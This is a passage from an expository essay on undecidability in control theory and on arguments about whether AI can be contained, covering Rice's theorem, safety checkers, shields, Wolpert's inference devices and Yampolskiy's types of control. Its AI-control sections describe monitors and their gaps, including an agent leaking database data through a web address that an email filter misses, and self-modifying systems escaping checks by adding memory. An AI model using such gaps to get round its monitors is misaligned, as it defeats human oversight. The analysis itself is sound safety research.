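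No algorithm can tell, for every such plant, whether some list of actions achieves the goal. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents three proofs of this, the oldest by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda from 1969. It also constructs a plant with 11 states and 53 actions. Even for this plant alone, no algorithm can tell, for all starting probabilities of the states, whether some list of actions reaches the target with a probability above 1/4.

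A proof that Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched in 1989 shows most clearly how a plant without a computer can encode a computation. It uses larger plants, and Rote's version of it follows.

1. A two-counter machine has a finite set of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. At each step it checks which counters are at zero, changes each counter by at most 1, and goes to another instruction. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that such machines can compute whatever a Turing machine can, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary one halts.
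2. The controller's list of actions is supposed to spell out a complete run of the machine, from start to halt. A counter value of 5 appears as a block of five identical actions. With finitely many states, the plant can check that the run begins and ends properly and obeys the instructions. It cannot remember an arbitrarily large number, so it cannot check directly that each block has the right length.
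3. To compare blocks of lengths i and j, the plant tosses four coins. It tosses a red coin twice for each action in one block, an orange coin twice for each action in the other, and a blue and a green coin once for each action in either. It remembers only whether each coin has always come up heads. If i = j, all four coins have had the same number of tosses and the same chance of a perfect record. If not, either red or orange has had fewer tosses than blue and green, so its chance is better. The plant reports "different" if only red or orange has a perfect record, "same" if only blue or green has one, and otherwise nothing.
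4. The plant also keeps track of i − j modulo 12, which exposes any difference that is not a multiple of 12. If the lengths are 10 and 22, it tosses the red coin 20 times and the blue and green coins 32 times each. "Different" is then at least 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as likely as "same", and the same holds for every other pair of unequal lengths.
5. The plant makes such a comparison for every change in a counter. It judges the run correct if all comparisons give "same" and incorrect if all give "different". Usually neither happens, and the controller has to submit the run again. For a genuine run the two verdicts are equally likely. For a faulty run, "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely.
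6. The plant moves to the target at the first verdict of "correct", unless ten verdicts of "incorrect" come before it.

If the machine halts, a controller that repeats the genuine run often enough reaches the target with a probability above 99%. If the machine does not halt, there is no genuine complete run to repeat, and no list of actions reaches the target with a probability above 1%. An algorithm that could distinguish these cases would solve the halting problem.

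A rough estimate of the best achievable probability would also be enough to solve the problem, because of the gap between 99% and 1%. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) adapted the result to AI planning in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proving that no algorithm can determine whether a plan exists whose probability of success exceeds a given threshold. The equivalent problem is also undecidable for controllers that partially observe a plant and act forever, including those that only have to avoid certain states. So are the corresponding approximation problems.

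The procedure that deletes unsafe states always ends for a finite plant, but it requires the controller to see the state. A blind controller knows only how probable each state is, and there are infinitely many combinations of probabilities. But if the controller must succeed with certainty, only the set of possible states matters. A plant with n states has 2ⁿ such sets, so the procedure can run on them and will end. *Complexity of Conditional Planning* covers plans of this kind, which keep a partially observed system within the desired states forever.

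The question is also decidable if the list has a maximum length, because a program can then try every list up to that length. The lists in the proof are extremely long. For a machine that halts after m steps, Rote estimates that the controller must repeat the run about 5 × 4^(m²) times, or about 8 × 10⁶⁰ times when m = 10.

### Plants that switch between two rules

A linear plant without a controller follows the rule x(t+1) = Ax(t), and the eigenvalues of A show whether its state can grow without limit. Suppose instead that a disturbance chooses the matrix at each step from a finite set:

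x(t+1) = A(t)x(t).

An engineer would like to know whether the state stays bounded for every starting point and every sequence of choices. *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) proved that no algorithm can decide this for all sets of matrices with rational entries, even if each set contains only two matrices.

They encode the blind controller's problem. The set contains a probabilistic automaton's transition matrices, one for each action, and one extra matrix. When the disturbance chooses the extra matrix, the plant discards the probability outside the target state, divides the rest by the threshold λ, and starts again from the initial distribution with that amount. Take λ = 1/2 and the automaton just described. If the counter machine halts, a long enough run followed by a restart multiplies the total by more than 1.98, and repeating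 this makes the state grow without limit. If the machine does not halt, each such round multiplies the total by at most 0.02, and the state stays bounded. A standard construction then packs all the matrices into two larger ones. Without that packing, three 20 × 20 matrices or six 9 × 9 matrices are enough, according to *Undecidability of consistency of generalized probabilistic theories* (2026).

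Blondel and Tsitsiklis also considered plants that use one matrix when a certain weighted sum of the state variables is at least zero and another when it is negative. Whether all trajectories of such a plant stay bounded is undecidable even without a disturbance.

The joint spectral radius is the largest average factor per step by which any sequence of the matrices can stretch the state in the long run. The difficulty arises only when it is exactly 1. An algorithm can compute upper and lower bounds on the radius that are as close together as one likes. If the radius is below 1, an upper bound eventually shows this, and if it is above 1, a lower bound does. If it is exactly 1, the algorithm runs forever. It is therefore always possible to compute the radius to within 0.001, though the calculation may be very long. For matrices of whole numbers, boundedness is decidable even when the radius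 is 1, and *Efficient algorithms for deciding the type of growth of products* gives a simple criterion for those without negative entries.

### Programs that see different inputs

A synthesis tool can always determine whether a single program can meet a specification in temporal logic. Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, asked the same question about several processors connected in a given arrangement. Each processor runs its own finite-state program, and together the programs must meet the specification for all inputs from the environment. Pnueli and Rosner proved that no algorithm can decide, for every arrangement and specification, whether such programs exist.

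Two processors are enough to make the problem undecidable if each receives inputs that the other does not see. Finkbeiner and Schewe, in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, call this an information fork and prove that the problem is decidable exactly when an arrangement contains none. For example, there is a fork if two programs operate the gates at the two ends of a canal lock and each sees only the boats on its own side. Sending one program's readings to the other as well removes the fork, and so does fixing one of the two programs in advance. A chain in which each processor passes data only to the next has no fork either. Even when an algorithm exists, it can be hopelessly slow. Pnueli and Rosner found that the running time for hierarchical arrangements is non-elementary, which means that no stack of exponentials of fixed height (2 to the power of 2 to the power of ... n) bounds it.

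### The containment theorem

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied computability theory to an AI far more intelligent than any human. They released a first version with the same proof in 2016. They imagined a checker, Harm(R, D), that, for any program R and input D, always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm people. A second program would then run R if and only if the checker found it harmless.

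1. Suppose that somebody has written Harm.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation from the world, so the run by itself harms nobody.
3. Write a program HaltHarm that first runs T on I and then, if that run ever ends, carries out a harmful action.
4. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I. By applying Harm to HaltHarm, one could find out whether any program halts on any input. So Harm cannot exist.

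The construction is the same as for the tank with a computer at its inlet, except that harm replaces overflow. The theorem is a special case of Rice's theorem. To extend the result from all programs to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any program, that its input may include any program, and that its instructions include at least one that harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem for it.

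The assumption as stated is too weak for this conclusion. A computer that runs any program it receives but skips the harmful instruction can still perform every computation, and it never harms anyone. The proof applies only if the machine would actually run arbitrary programs and do harm or not depending on their results.

The theorem also concerns a checker that never approves a harmful program and never refuses a harmless one. A checker that approves a program only after verifying a proof of its harmlessness never approves a harmful one, but it does refuse some harmless ones. The theorem implies that any checker that never approves a harmful program must either refuse some harmless programs or sometimes fail to answer. In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions and say that the best case is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. They do not separate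 the two kinds of error, although refusing a harmless program does not cause the kind of harm they want to prevent.

They show how hard the problem is in practice by comparing it with the busy beaver problem, which is to find the Turing machine with n states that writes the most symbols before halting. When they wrote, about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable, but people can still settle particular cases.

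### One program or all programs

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, centres on this distinction. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers want to know about a particular program, which they can write to make a proof easier. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence may run arbitrary programs, since engineers could build one that does not. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program but normally chooses one for a reason.

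CSER is right on the logic, because undecidability concerns a family of programs, not any single one. A trained AI model is a single program, so the theorem does not rule out a proof that it is safe. Whether anyone can find such a proof is a separate question, since the program was produced by training and nobody wrote it with a proof in mind. CSER grants that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

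Its suggestion about arbitrary programs is harder to follow than it was in 2021, because many AI agents now write and run programs as part of their work. Each program an agent writes is also a particular one, but nobody designed it to be proved safe, and a safety proof for the agent would have to cover every program the agent might write.

### Machines that always halt

The proof uses a program that may run for ever, so one response is to rule out such programs. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI from components with proven properties and guaranteeing that it always stops. They assume that someone has already written a judge function, a program that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input. The question is then whether the judge function would accept an AI system's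 outputs for all inputs.

For an ordinary feed-forward neural network with inputs of L bits, this is decidable. The network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops, so one can run it on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each result. Melo and colleagues conclude more generally that a guarantee of halting makes alignment and other properties decidable, but this is false unless the length of the inputs is also limited. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs some other program p for n steps, and gives a harmful output if p has halted by then and a harmless one if not. It halts on every input, but it gives a harmful output for some n exactly when p halts, so no algorithm can decide for every program of this kind whether it is safe.

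A limit on memory has a similar effect. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. Without outside input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps, and if it returns, it repeats the same cycle forever. With outside input, the procedure that deletes unsafe states still ends. The halting problem is undecidable only for machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has.

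This makes the question decidable, but not easy. One kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2⁸⁰ possibilities as a limit on what is tractable, and an input of ten characters has that many. *Many bounded versions of undecidable problems are NP-hard* (2022) states the general pattern in its title. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of puzzles, such as scheduling, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case.

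These figures are for the worst case and the crudest method. A proof can cover a huge number of states at once, and engineers found a supervisor for the MRI scanner that Wonham and colleagues describe, despite the size of its model.

Melo and colleagues offer a less demanding alternative to checking all inputs. While the system is running, the judge checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This works for every model that halts, as long as the judge always halts too, but all the difficulty then lies in writing the judge.

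It also covers only single outputs. An AI agent consists of a model in a loop that acts on its own earlier outputs, and such a loop may never end or may reach a harmful result by a series of acceptable steps. Melo and colleagues' remedy for endless loops is a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving the agent a utility function,

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

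in which the cost of time C(t) eventually exceeds any reward R(s). These are not equivalent. A counter stops the agent whatever it computes. The cost only makes stopping the better choice, so it works only if the agent actually maximizes U, which would itself need a proof.

### Finite machines of every size

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues against Melo and colleagues that the obstruction remains even when only finite machines are considered. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic is the language of "for all" and "there is", and a finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them.

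The proof again encodes a computation. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a grid with a row for each moment and a column for each tape cell. The sentence requires the first row to show M's starting position, each later row to follow from the one before by M's rules, and some row to show that M has halted. A finite grid can satisfy the sentence exactly when M halts, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M runs for ever. No algorithm can list all the machines that run for ever.

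Gumbau Mezquita concludes that one can check a safety property for any single finite hardware configuration but not, in general, for all finite configurations together. This is correct, and it counts against any claim that finiteness alone is enough to make safety decidable. It does not affect Melo and colleagues' decidable case, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only when there is no upper limit on size. Someone with a particular computer needs an answer for that computer, or perhaps for all computers up to a certain size, and an algorithm can check all of those because there are finitely many.

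He answers that a self-modifying AI may move to a new configuration after the check. But if the whole system has n bits of memory, its program is stored in those bits, so rewriting the program only moves the system among the same 2ⁿ states. The obstacle returns if the system can keep adding memory, for example by renting more servers. Whether it can depends on where the system boundary lies and whether anyone enforces it.

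He adds that even a single finite configuration can be hard to check. In the worst case the task is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. From the usual assumption that P and PSPACE are different, he infers that some specifications have no sub-exponential checking procedure. The assumption is too weak to support that conclusion, because it would rule out only polynomial-time procedures, and some growth rates fall between polynomial and exponential. His result is still evidence against a general method that is both exact and fast.

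### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's other main argument concerns self-modification with unlimited memory. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program x into its successor Φ(x). Suppose that what Φ(x) computes depends only on what x computes, and that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under these assumptions and a further technical condition, he proves that no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property of x.

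From this he concludes that no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be safe, even if the present one is known to be. The theorem does not imply this, and his own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rule Φ produces a successor that answers only the input 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so anyone who knows that the present program is safe also knows that the next one will not be. The undecidable question in this example is whether the present program is safe.

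The conclusion does hold for other rules. Suppose a program counts as safe if it gives an answer to the input 0. Suppose also that its successor, on receiving 0, runs the present version's output for the input 1 as a program, and answers only when that program halts. The present version may be obviously safe, while its successor is safe only if an arbitrary program halts.

The developer, however, can choose the rule. A fixed checking program might allow the system to switch to a new version only if that version comes with a proof of safety. Every version is then safe, provided that the system cannot alter the checker, and nobody has to predict what the system will propose. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method, called proof-carrying code, and notes its drawback that the system cannot make a safe change if the proof is too complex. But the method contradicts his claim that only a system that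 has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety, because a system with such a checker could go on changing for ever.

For any growing but finite series of practical tests, he also constructs a system that passes every test at every stage and fails on the next input. He is right that passing finitely many tests proves nothing about other inputs. He then argues that every verifier that finishes in finite time has the same limitation, because it can inspect only a finite amount of behaviour. But he overlooks verifiers that read the program. A short proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as it does for CSER's program that always prints the same sentence.

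### Checking actions instead of programs

All these arguments concern predictions about what a program will do. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) proposes to govern a program's effects on the world without predicting them. McCann, who works at the software company Mashin, distinguishes what a system can do from what its rules cover. In most AI systems, different people define these two things by different means, so some capabilities have no rule and some rules concern capabilities the system lacks.

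One of his examples is an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web, with a filter that checks its outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent can still leak sensitive data from the database by writing them into a web address and opening it, because the filter checks only email. Such gaps matter more as agents take more actions. If a monitor covers 99% of a system's actions and the gaps are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 actions escapes it.

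In McCann's design, the program contains no instructions that act on the world. It can only compute and issue requests in a fixed format, such as "send this message to this address". A separate component checks whether the program has permission for each request, then carries it out or refuses it. Operating systems and databases already work this way. Rice's theorem does not apply to the check, because the component examines a finite piece of data rather than a program's future behaviour. McCann reports 454 machine-checked theorems about such a system, including one that every effect passes through the check. In his measurements, the checks added no noticeable delay.

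The design replaces the undecidable question with an easier one, but how well it protects the data depends on the rule that the component enforces. In the example, the request to open the web address does reach the component. If the rule simply allows the agent to browse, the component approves the request and the data leave anyway. To stop them, the rule would have to limit the addresses or track where the data came from. McCann acknowledges that such a system will enforce even a bad policy, and that developers would have to rebuild most existing agents to use it.

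### Stopping what nobody can predict

Such a component can easily contain HaltHarm, the program from the containment proof. The component lets T run and blocks the harmful action if HaltHarm requests it, which never happens if T never halts. Nobody needs to know in advance whether T will halt, and the same component works for every T and every input.

The tank shows how this works for a plant. Suppose that levels 1, 2 and 3 are safe, the inflow is now only 0 or 1, and the drain has capacity 2. Some large program that nobody understands chooses the drain setting. A monitor reads the level and permits only these choices:

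| Level | Permitted drain settings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 |

If the program proposes anything else, or proposes nothing in time, the monitor uses a permitted setting instead. Every permitted choice leads to a safe level, so the tank stays safe forever. It may be undecidable for programs in general whether the program will ever propose to drain 2 units at level 2, but the tank's safety does not depend on the answer. Machine learning researchers call such a monitor a shield.

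In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that if a monitor watches a program's steps and can only halt the program, it can enforce only safety rules. In the technical sense, a safety rule is one where every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. "Never send this file" is a safety rule, but "answer every request eventually" is not, because an answer could always still come, and halting the program would not produce one.

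The monitor must also receive each action before it takes effect, detect from the record so far whether the action would break the rule, and be able to block it. Detecting a violation is simple for a drain setting but may be very hard for a message whose harm depends on how its reader will use it.

Blocking an action must also leave the plant in a state from which it can stay safe. Stopping an aeroplane's autopilot, for example, does not make the aeroplane safe. A monitor therefore has to keep the plant within the set of states that remain after the deletion procedure, rather than only refuse actions that would be unsafe at the next step. If no states remain, as in the original tank with the weaker drain, no monitor can keep the plant safe.

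## Controllers that are part of the world they control

Nearly every plant so far has been separate from its controller, as the tank is from its monitor, and the goals have concerned only the plant. But a controller is also a physical object, with settings, readings and a memory. If the system is defined to include both, some of what the controller might have to know or steer depends on the controller itself.

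Suppose a computer beside the tank must announce every hour whether water will flow in during the next hour. The computer's display controls the inlet valve, which opens when the display shows "no" and stays shut when it shows "yes". Every announcement is false, and a faster computer or better sensors would not help. Yet anyone who watches the display without affecting the valve can predict the inflow perfectly.

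### Popper and MacKay on self-prediction

Philosophers discussed such cases long before anyone had a general theorem about them. Izolda Takács traces the argument to two 1950 articles in which Karl Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Gödel's work. Popper was arguing against a view that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future because it knew every force and position in nature. Popper asked whether a predictor inside the world could do this.

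Donald MacKay, who studied the brain, gave a version that does not use Gödel. He granted for the sake of argument that a brain might be as predictable as clockwork. Suppose a scientist has a complete and accurate description of a woman's brain, from which it follows that she will order tea. Onlookers are right to believe the description. But if she came to believe it, the new belief would physically change her brain, and the description would be out of date. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, MacKay (1970) therefore denies that the description has a claim to her "unconditional assent", meaning assent that people must give once they accept the theory and the data. The predicted date of an eclipse does have such a claim, because nobody's beliefs affect when the eclipse happens.

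The physicist David Wolpert replies in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) that the scientist could allow for the effect of telling her, as engineers routinely calculate with predictions that influence what they predict. For example, suppose the radio forecasts the queue at a bridge, and drivers react so that the actual queue is 120 cars minus half the forecast. A forecast of 120 produces a queue of 60, but a forecast of 80 produces a queue of 80. Mathematicians call 80 a fixed point. MacKay's narrower claim still holds, because drivers who doubted the forecast and ignored it would make it false, so they would not be mistaken to doubt it.

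The computer beside the tank has no fixed point, because both "yes" and "no" are false once displayed. Svozil (2016) makes this condition explicit in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, where his proof that self-inspection has limits assumes that measuring a property always changes its value. He adds that in classical physics the disturbance can be arbitrarily small if the object is heavy and the instrument light, whereas quantum mechanics sets a minimum.

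### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert replaced these informal arguments with a model of anything that gains knowledge of the universe from inside it. He later gave a simpler account of the model in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017).

Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe, each covering all of space and time. Every physical quantity is a function on U, because a complete history determines its value. An inference device is a pair of such functions:

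- X(u), the setup, which is how the device is configured in history u, including the question put to it.
- Y(u), the answer, which is "yes" in some histories and "no" in others.

Let Γ be a variable with at least two possible values, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ, there is a setup x such that in all histories with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = "yes" if and only if Γ(u) = γ.

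In other words, whichever value someone asks about, there is a way to set up the device that guarantees a correct answer. Wolpert gives a minimal example with three histories, to which the weather has been added here:

| History | Setup | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear |
| b | 2 | no | clear |
| c | 1 | no | cloudy |

Setup 1 occurs in histories a and c, where the answer is "yes" exactly when the sky is clear, so the device correctly answers "Is the sky clear?" Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where "no" is the correct answer to "Is the sky cloudy?" The device therefore infers the state of the sky.

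The definition covers so many activities because it does not mention time. In observation, someone sets up an instrument, the event happens, and the answer follows. In prediction, the answer comes before the event. In memory, the event comes before the setup. A device that controls a variable also has a setup and an answer, but its setup determines the variable's value as well.

The definition is also lenient. In the table, the device's answer about a cloudy sky counts as correct even though the sky is always clear when anyone asks. The device need not understand the question, and it may be right by accident. Wolpert kept the requirements weak on purpose, because if a device cannot do something under a weak definition, it cannot do it under a stricter one either.

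### Every device has a blind spot

For any device there is a variable that it cannot infer. The proof takes three steps.

1. Let Γ be the opposite of the device's own answer, so that Γ is "yes" when Y is "no" and "no" when Y is "yes".
2. To infer Γ, the device needs a setup that correctly answers "Is Γ 'yes'?" Under that setup, Y must be "yes" exactly when Γ is "yes".
3. But Γ is "yes" exactly when Y is "no". So Y would have to be "yes" exactly when it is "no", which is impossible in any history.

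In a deterministic universe, this variable can be a fact about the future. The states of the universe in which Laplace's intellect is thinking "yes" at 11 o'clock will turn into a definite set of states by noon. At 10 o'clock, the intellect is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside that set, and it answers at 11. If it thinks "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it thinks "no", the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong. Wolpert concludes that even a universe that ran like a giant clock could not contain an intellect that reliably predicted everything about the universe's future.

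The proof does not rely on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light. It holds even if the universe has only finitely many states and the device can solve the halting problem, and even if someone typed the true answer into the device beforehand. The device does not have to contain a description of itself or be able to think about itself. The self-reference comes from the variable, which the prover defines from the device's answer, just as the diagonal argument defines a program from a supposed halting test.

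Laplace could build a second intellect that can infer the variable his first one cannot. But the two intellects, together with whatever chooses between them, form a larger device, and by the same theorem there is some variable that this device cannot infer. Which variable that is depends on the device. In any universe with more than two possible histories, every variable can be inferred by some device, although Wolpert proves this using a device that can force history to match its answers, which nobody could build.

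A device can have a blind spot even when its output carries full information. The display beside the tank, like a sensor that is always wrong, is fully informative to anyone who knows to reverse it. Wolpert therefore does not measure inference by mutual information, which is as high for a device that is always wrong as for one that is always right.

### Two devices in the same universe

Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other's answers. To see why, suppose two such devices, Alice and Bob, can each correctly answer the questions "Is the other's answer 'yes'?" and "Is the other's answer 'no'?" The table gives the condition for both to be right.

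| | Bob's question: is Alice's answer "yes"? | Bob's question: is Alice's answer "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's question: is Bob's answer "yes"?** | Their answers agree | Impossible |
| **Alice's question: is Bob's answer "no"?** | Impossible | Their answers differ |

When the two devices are asked different kinds of questions, one is right only if their answers agree and the other only if their answers differ, so one device is wrong. These combinations of questions can occur because the devices are distinguishable.

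The theorem allows Alice to infer Bob when Bob does not infer Alice. In a group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest. Two devices that are not distinguishable may infer each other. For instance, if Alice and Bob must always get the same kind of question, the impossible combinations never arise.

For devices that are only usually right, Wolpert defines accuracy as the probability of a right answer minus the probability of a wrong one, using the best setup for each question and averaging over the questions. Perfect inference has accuracy 1 and coin-tossing has accuracy 0. Suppose that each device has two setups, equally likely and statistically independent of the other's. Then

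accuracy of Alice × accuracy of Bob ≤ 1/4.

The number follows from the table, whose four combinations are equally likely. In two of them at least one device is wrong, so the two accuracies add up to at most 1. Their product is largest when both are 1/2, which means each device is right three quarters of the time. Wolpert's introduction describes this as a result about probabilities of error, but the theorem multiplies accuracies. He compares the result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle but notes that his framework has no measure of distance or time, so the two are alike only in form.

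The bound depends heavily on the independence of the setups. Wolpert also constructs two distinguishable devices that infer each other almost perfectly. In his example, both devices are nearly always asked "Is the other's answer 'yes'?", and their answers then agree. If each of the other three combinations of questions has a probability of 2%, both accuracies are about 0.98. One device must still sometimes fail, but this barely reduces their accuracy.

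### What the theorems say about control

Wolpert distinguishes two degrees of power over a variable Γ. A device semi-controls Γ if, for every value of Γ, it has a setup that forces Γ to take that value. It controls Γ if its answers about Γ are also right. For each question about whether Γ has a certain value, one setup must make "yes" both the device's answer and the truth, and another must do the same for "no". He adds this second condition because, in his view, someone who forces a variable to a value without knowing which value does not fully control it.

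Control in this sense includes inference, so the theorems about inference also apply to control. No device controls its own answer, and no two distinguishable devices control each other's answers. But these results come entirely from requiring the answers to be correct. If an operator can choose what the display beside the tank shows, the computer semi-controls the inflow, because "no" brings water and "yes" stops it. It fails to control the inflow only because no setup makes the display answer "Will water flow in?" correctly. Similarly, a device whose setup fixes its answer semi-controls that answer.

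Keeping the tank at a safe level requires less than semi-control. The controller needs one rule that keeps the water between levels 1 and 3 in every allowed history. It does not need rules that produce a flood or a drought on demand, and it does not have to report the result. Wolpert's theorems about control therefore do not show that such a goal is impossible to achieve.

One of his results does concern semi-control, and it applies when two devices each have full power over the other's setup. Take any setup a of Alice. Some setup b of Bob forces Alice into a, and some setup a′ of Alice forces Bob into b. In a history where Alice has setup a′, Bob has b, and so Alice has a. Therefore a′ and a are the same setup, so a forces b and b forces a. Two devices with more than one setup each therefore can't both have this power over each other and be set independently.

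Supervision may also require one device to check whether another's answers are correct. Wolpert proves that no device can do this for all others. For any checker, he constructs a second device that always gives the same answer as the checker, and chooses the second device's questions so that this answer is right exactly when it is "no". If the checker's "yes" means "the other device is right", every verdict is wrong. As with the inlet, the verdict must be able to affect the device being checked. This construction would not work against a checker whose verdict stays hidden from the other device until that device has finished.

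Another limit comes from counting. Suppose a device can consider n questions and answer "yes" or "no" to each. That gives 2n combinations of a question and an answer. To monitor itself completely, the device would need a separate question for each combination ("Is the device considering question 5 and answering 'no'?"), but it has only n questions. So a device with finitely many questions cannot monitor itself completely, however accurate its answers are.

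### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved without using a contrary variable that an observer cannot distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system changes over time.

*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that, in the classical case, this limit arises because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. At least two states of the whole therefore differ only in the part outside the observer. The observer has the same readings and memory in both, so it must draw the same conclusion.

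In the tank example, the whole consists of the water and a controller whose memory holds the latest sensor reading. "Memory 2, water at level 2" and "memory 2, water at level 3" are different states of the whole, but the controller's memory is the same in both. If the sensor works, only the first state ever occurs, so the memory gives the correct level. If the sensor has failed, the controller cannot detect the failure from its memory alone, but an engineer with a separate gauge can tell the two states apart.

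The theorem rules out complete knowledge of a system that includes the controller, but a controller seldom needs that. A memory with five states can record five water levels, although it cannot record every joint state of the water and the memory. A controller that leaves out irrelevant detail may still have all the information its goal requires.

Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reaches a similar conclusion about self-observation by a diagonal argument instead of a comparison of sizes. Aerts calls an observation of a property perfect if the observer, in a suitable state, is certain to get "yes" whenever the system has the property, whatever else is true of the system. The observer must also be able to swap "yes" and "no" to test for the opposite property. Aerts proves that every such observer has some definite properties it cannot observe perfectly, and infers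 that no observer can perfectly observe its own state.

Neither result prevents a machine from containing a full description of its own rules. Some programs print their own text, and Svozil uses this fact to show that any deterministic system capable of universal computation can hold a complete theory of itself. The system still can't predict all of its future behaviour from that theory, because the halting problem rules out any general method for doing so. A description of the rules also doesn't include the system's present state, which changes as the system records it.

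### Moving the boundary

All the obstacles in Wolpert's and MacKay's arguments depend on whether the predictor is part of what it predicts. Fink's *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* makes this point about human decisions. People cannot know the result of their deliberation before they finish it, because they would then have nothing left to decide. An external observer with perfect physical knowledge might nevertheless predict the decision. The limit concerns what the decider can know and does not imply that the decision is undetermined.

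The same holds for the tank. If the electrician cuts the wire between the display and the valve, the inflow no longer depends on the announcement, and the computer may predict it as well as any other event. The computer may also predict the inflow with the wire in place if it prints its prediction in a locked box and shows something else on the display. It still cannot infer the opposite of whatever it prints, but that opposite no longer determines the inflow.

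To apply the theorem to a particular goal, one must therefore show that the goal depends on the controller's own answer in a way that makes every answer fail. Even then, a controller can sometimes control what it cannot predict. Suppose that the inlet can admit 0, 1 or 2 units, the drain has capacity 2, and a mechanism receives both the controller's prediction and its drain setting before it sets the inflow. The mechanism can make every prediction false, but the earlier rule of always draining one unit less than the current level still keeps the water between 1 and 3.

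No controller can hold the water at exactly level 2 against this mechanism, because it must choose the drain setting before the inflow, so the proof needs no theory of inference.

A change in the boundary can reverse this result too. Suppose the mechanism follows a fixed rule and admits one unit whenever the drain it watches is shut. An engineer who knows the rule can install a second drain that the mechanism does not watch. The controller then keeps the first drain shut and lets one unit out through the second at every step, so the water stays at level 2. If the mechanism watched both drains and responded to their total outflow, the controller would again have no setting that works.

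## Gödel-style arguments that AI cannot be controlled

The blind spot in Wolpert's theorem is a variable that always takes the opposite value to the device's answer. Three arguments about the limits of controlling AI use similar constructions. The first uses an order that contradicts itself, and the second uses a program that does the opposite of what an AI system predicts. The third concerns an AI that wants to build a successor and has to trust the successor's proofs.

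### Yampolskiy's four types of control

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) set out to prove that nobody can fully control a superintelligence. He accepts that people can control simple AI. For example, engineers can verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program from its source code. His argument concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

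He distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Implicit control: the car stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder of the road.
- Aligned control: the car infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
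- Delegated control: the car does not wait for an order. It stops at a gym, because it believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy claims that none of the four types of control can guarantee both safety and control. He argues separately against explicit and delegated control, and treats the other two types as mixtures of them.

### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control by imagining that someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has again failed to follow the order. He concludes that the AI is uncontrolled either way and compares the argument to Gödel's proof and to the liar paradox, "This sentence is false".

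The order to disobey is a paradox only if it means "disobey this very order". If it means "disobey my other orders", the AI can comply by ignoring the next instruction. The person then loses control, but only because they asked to.

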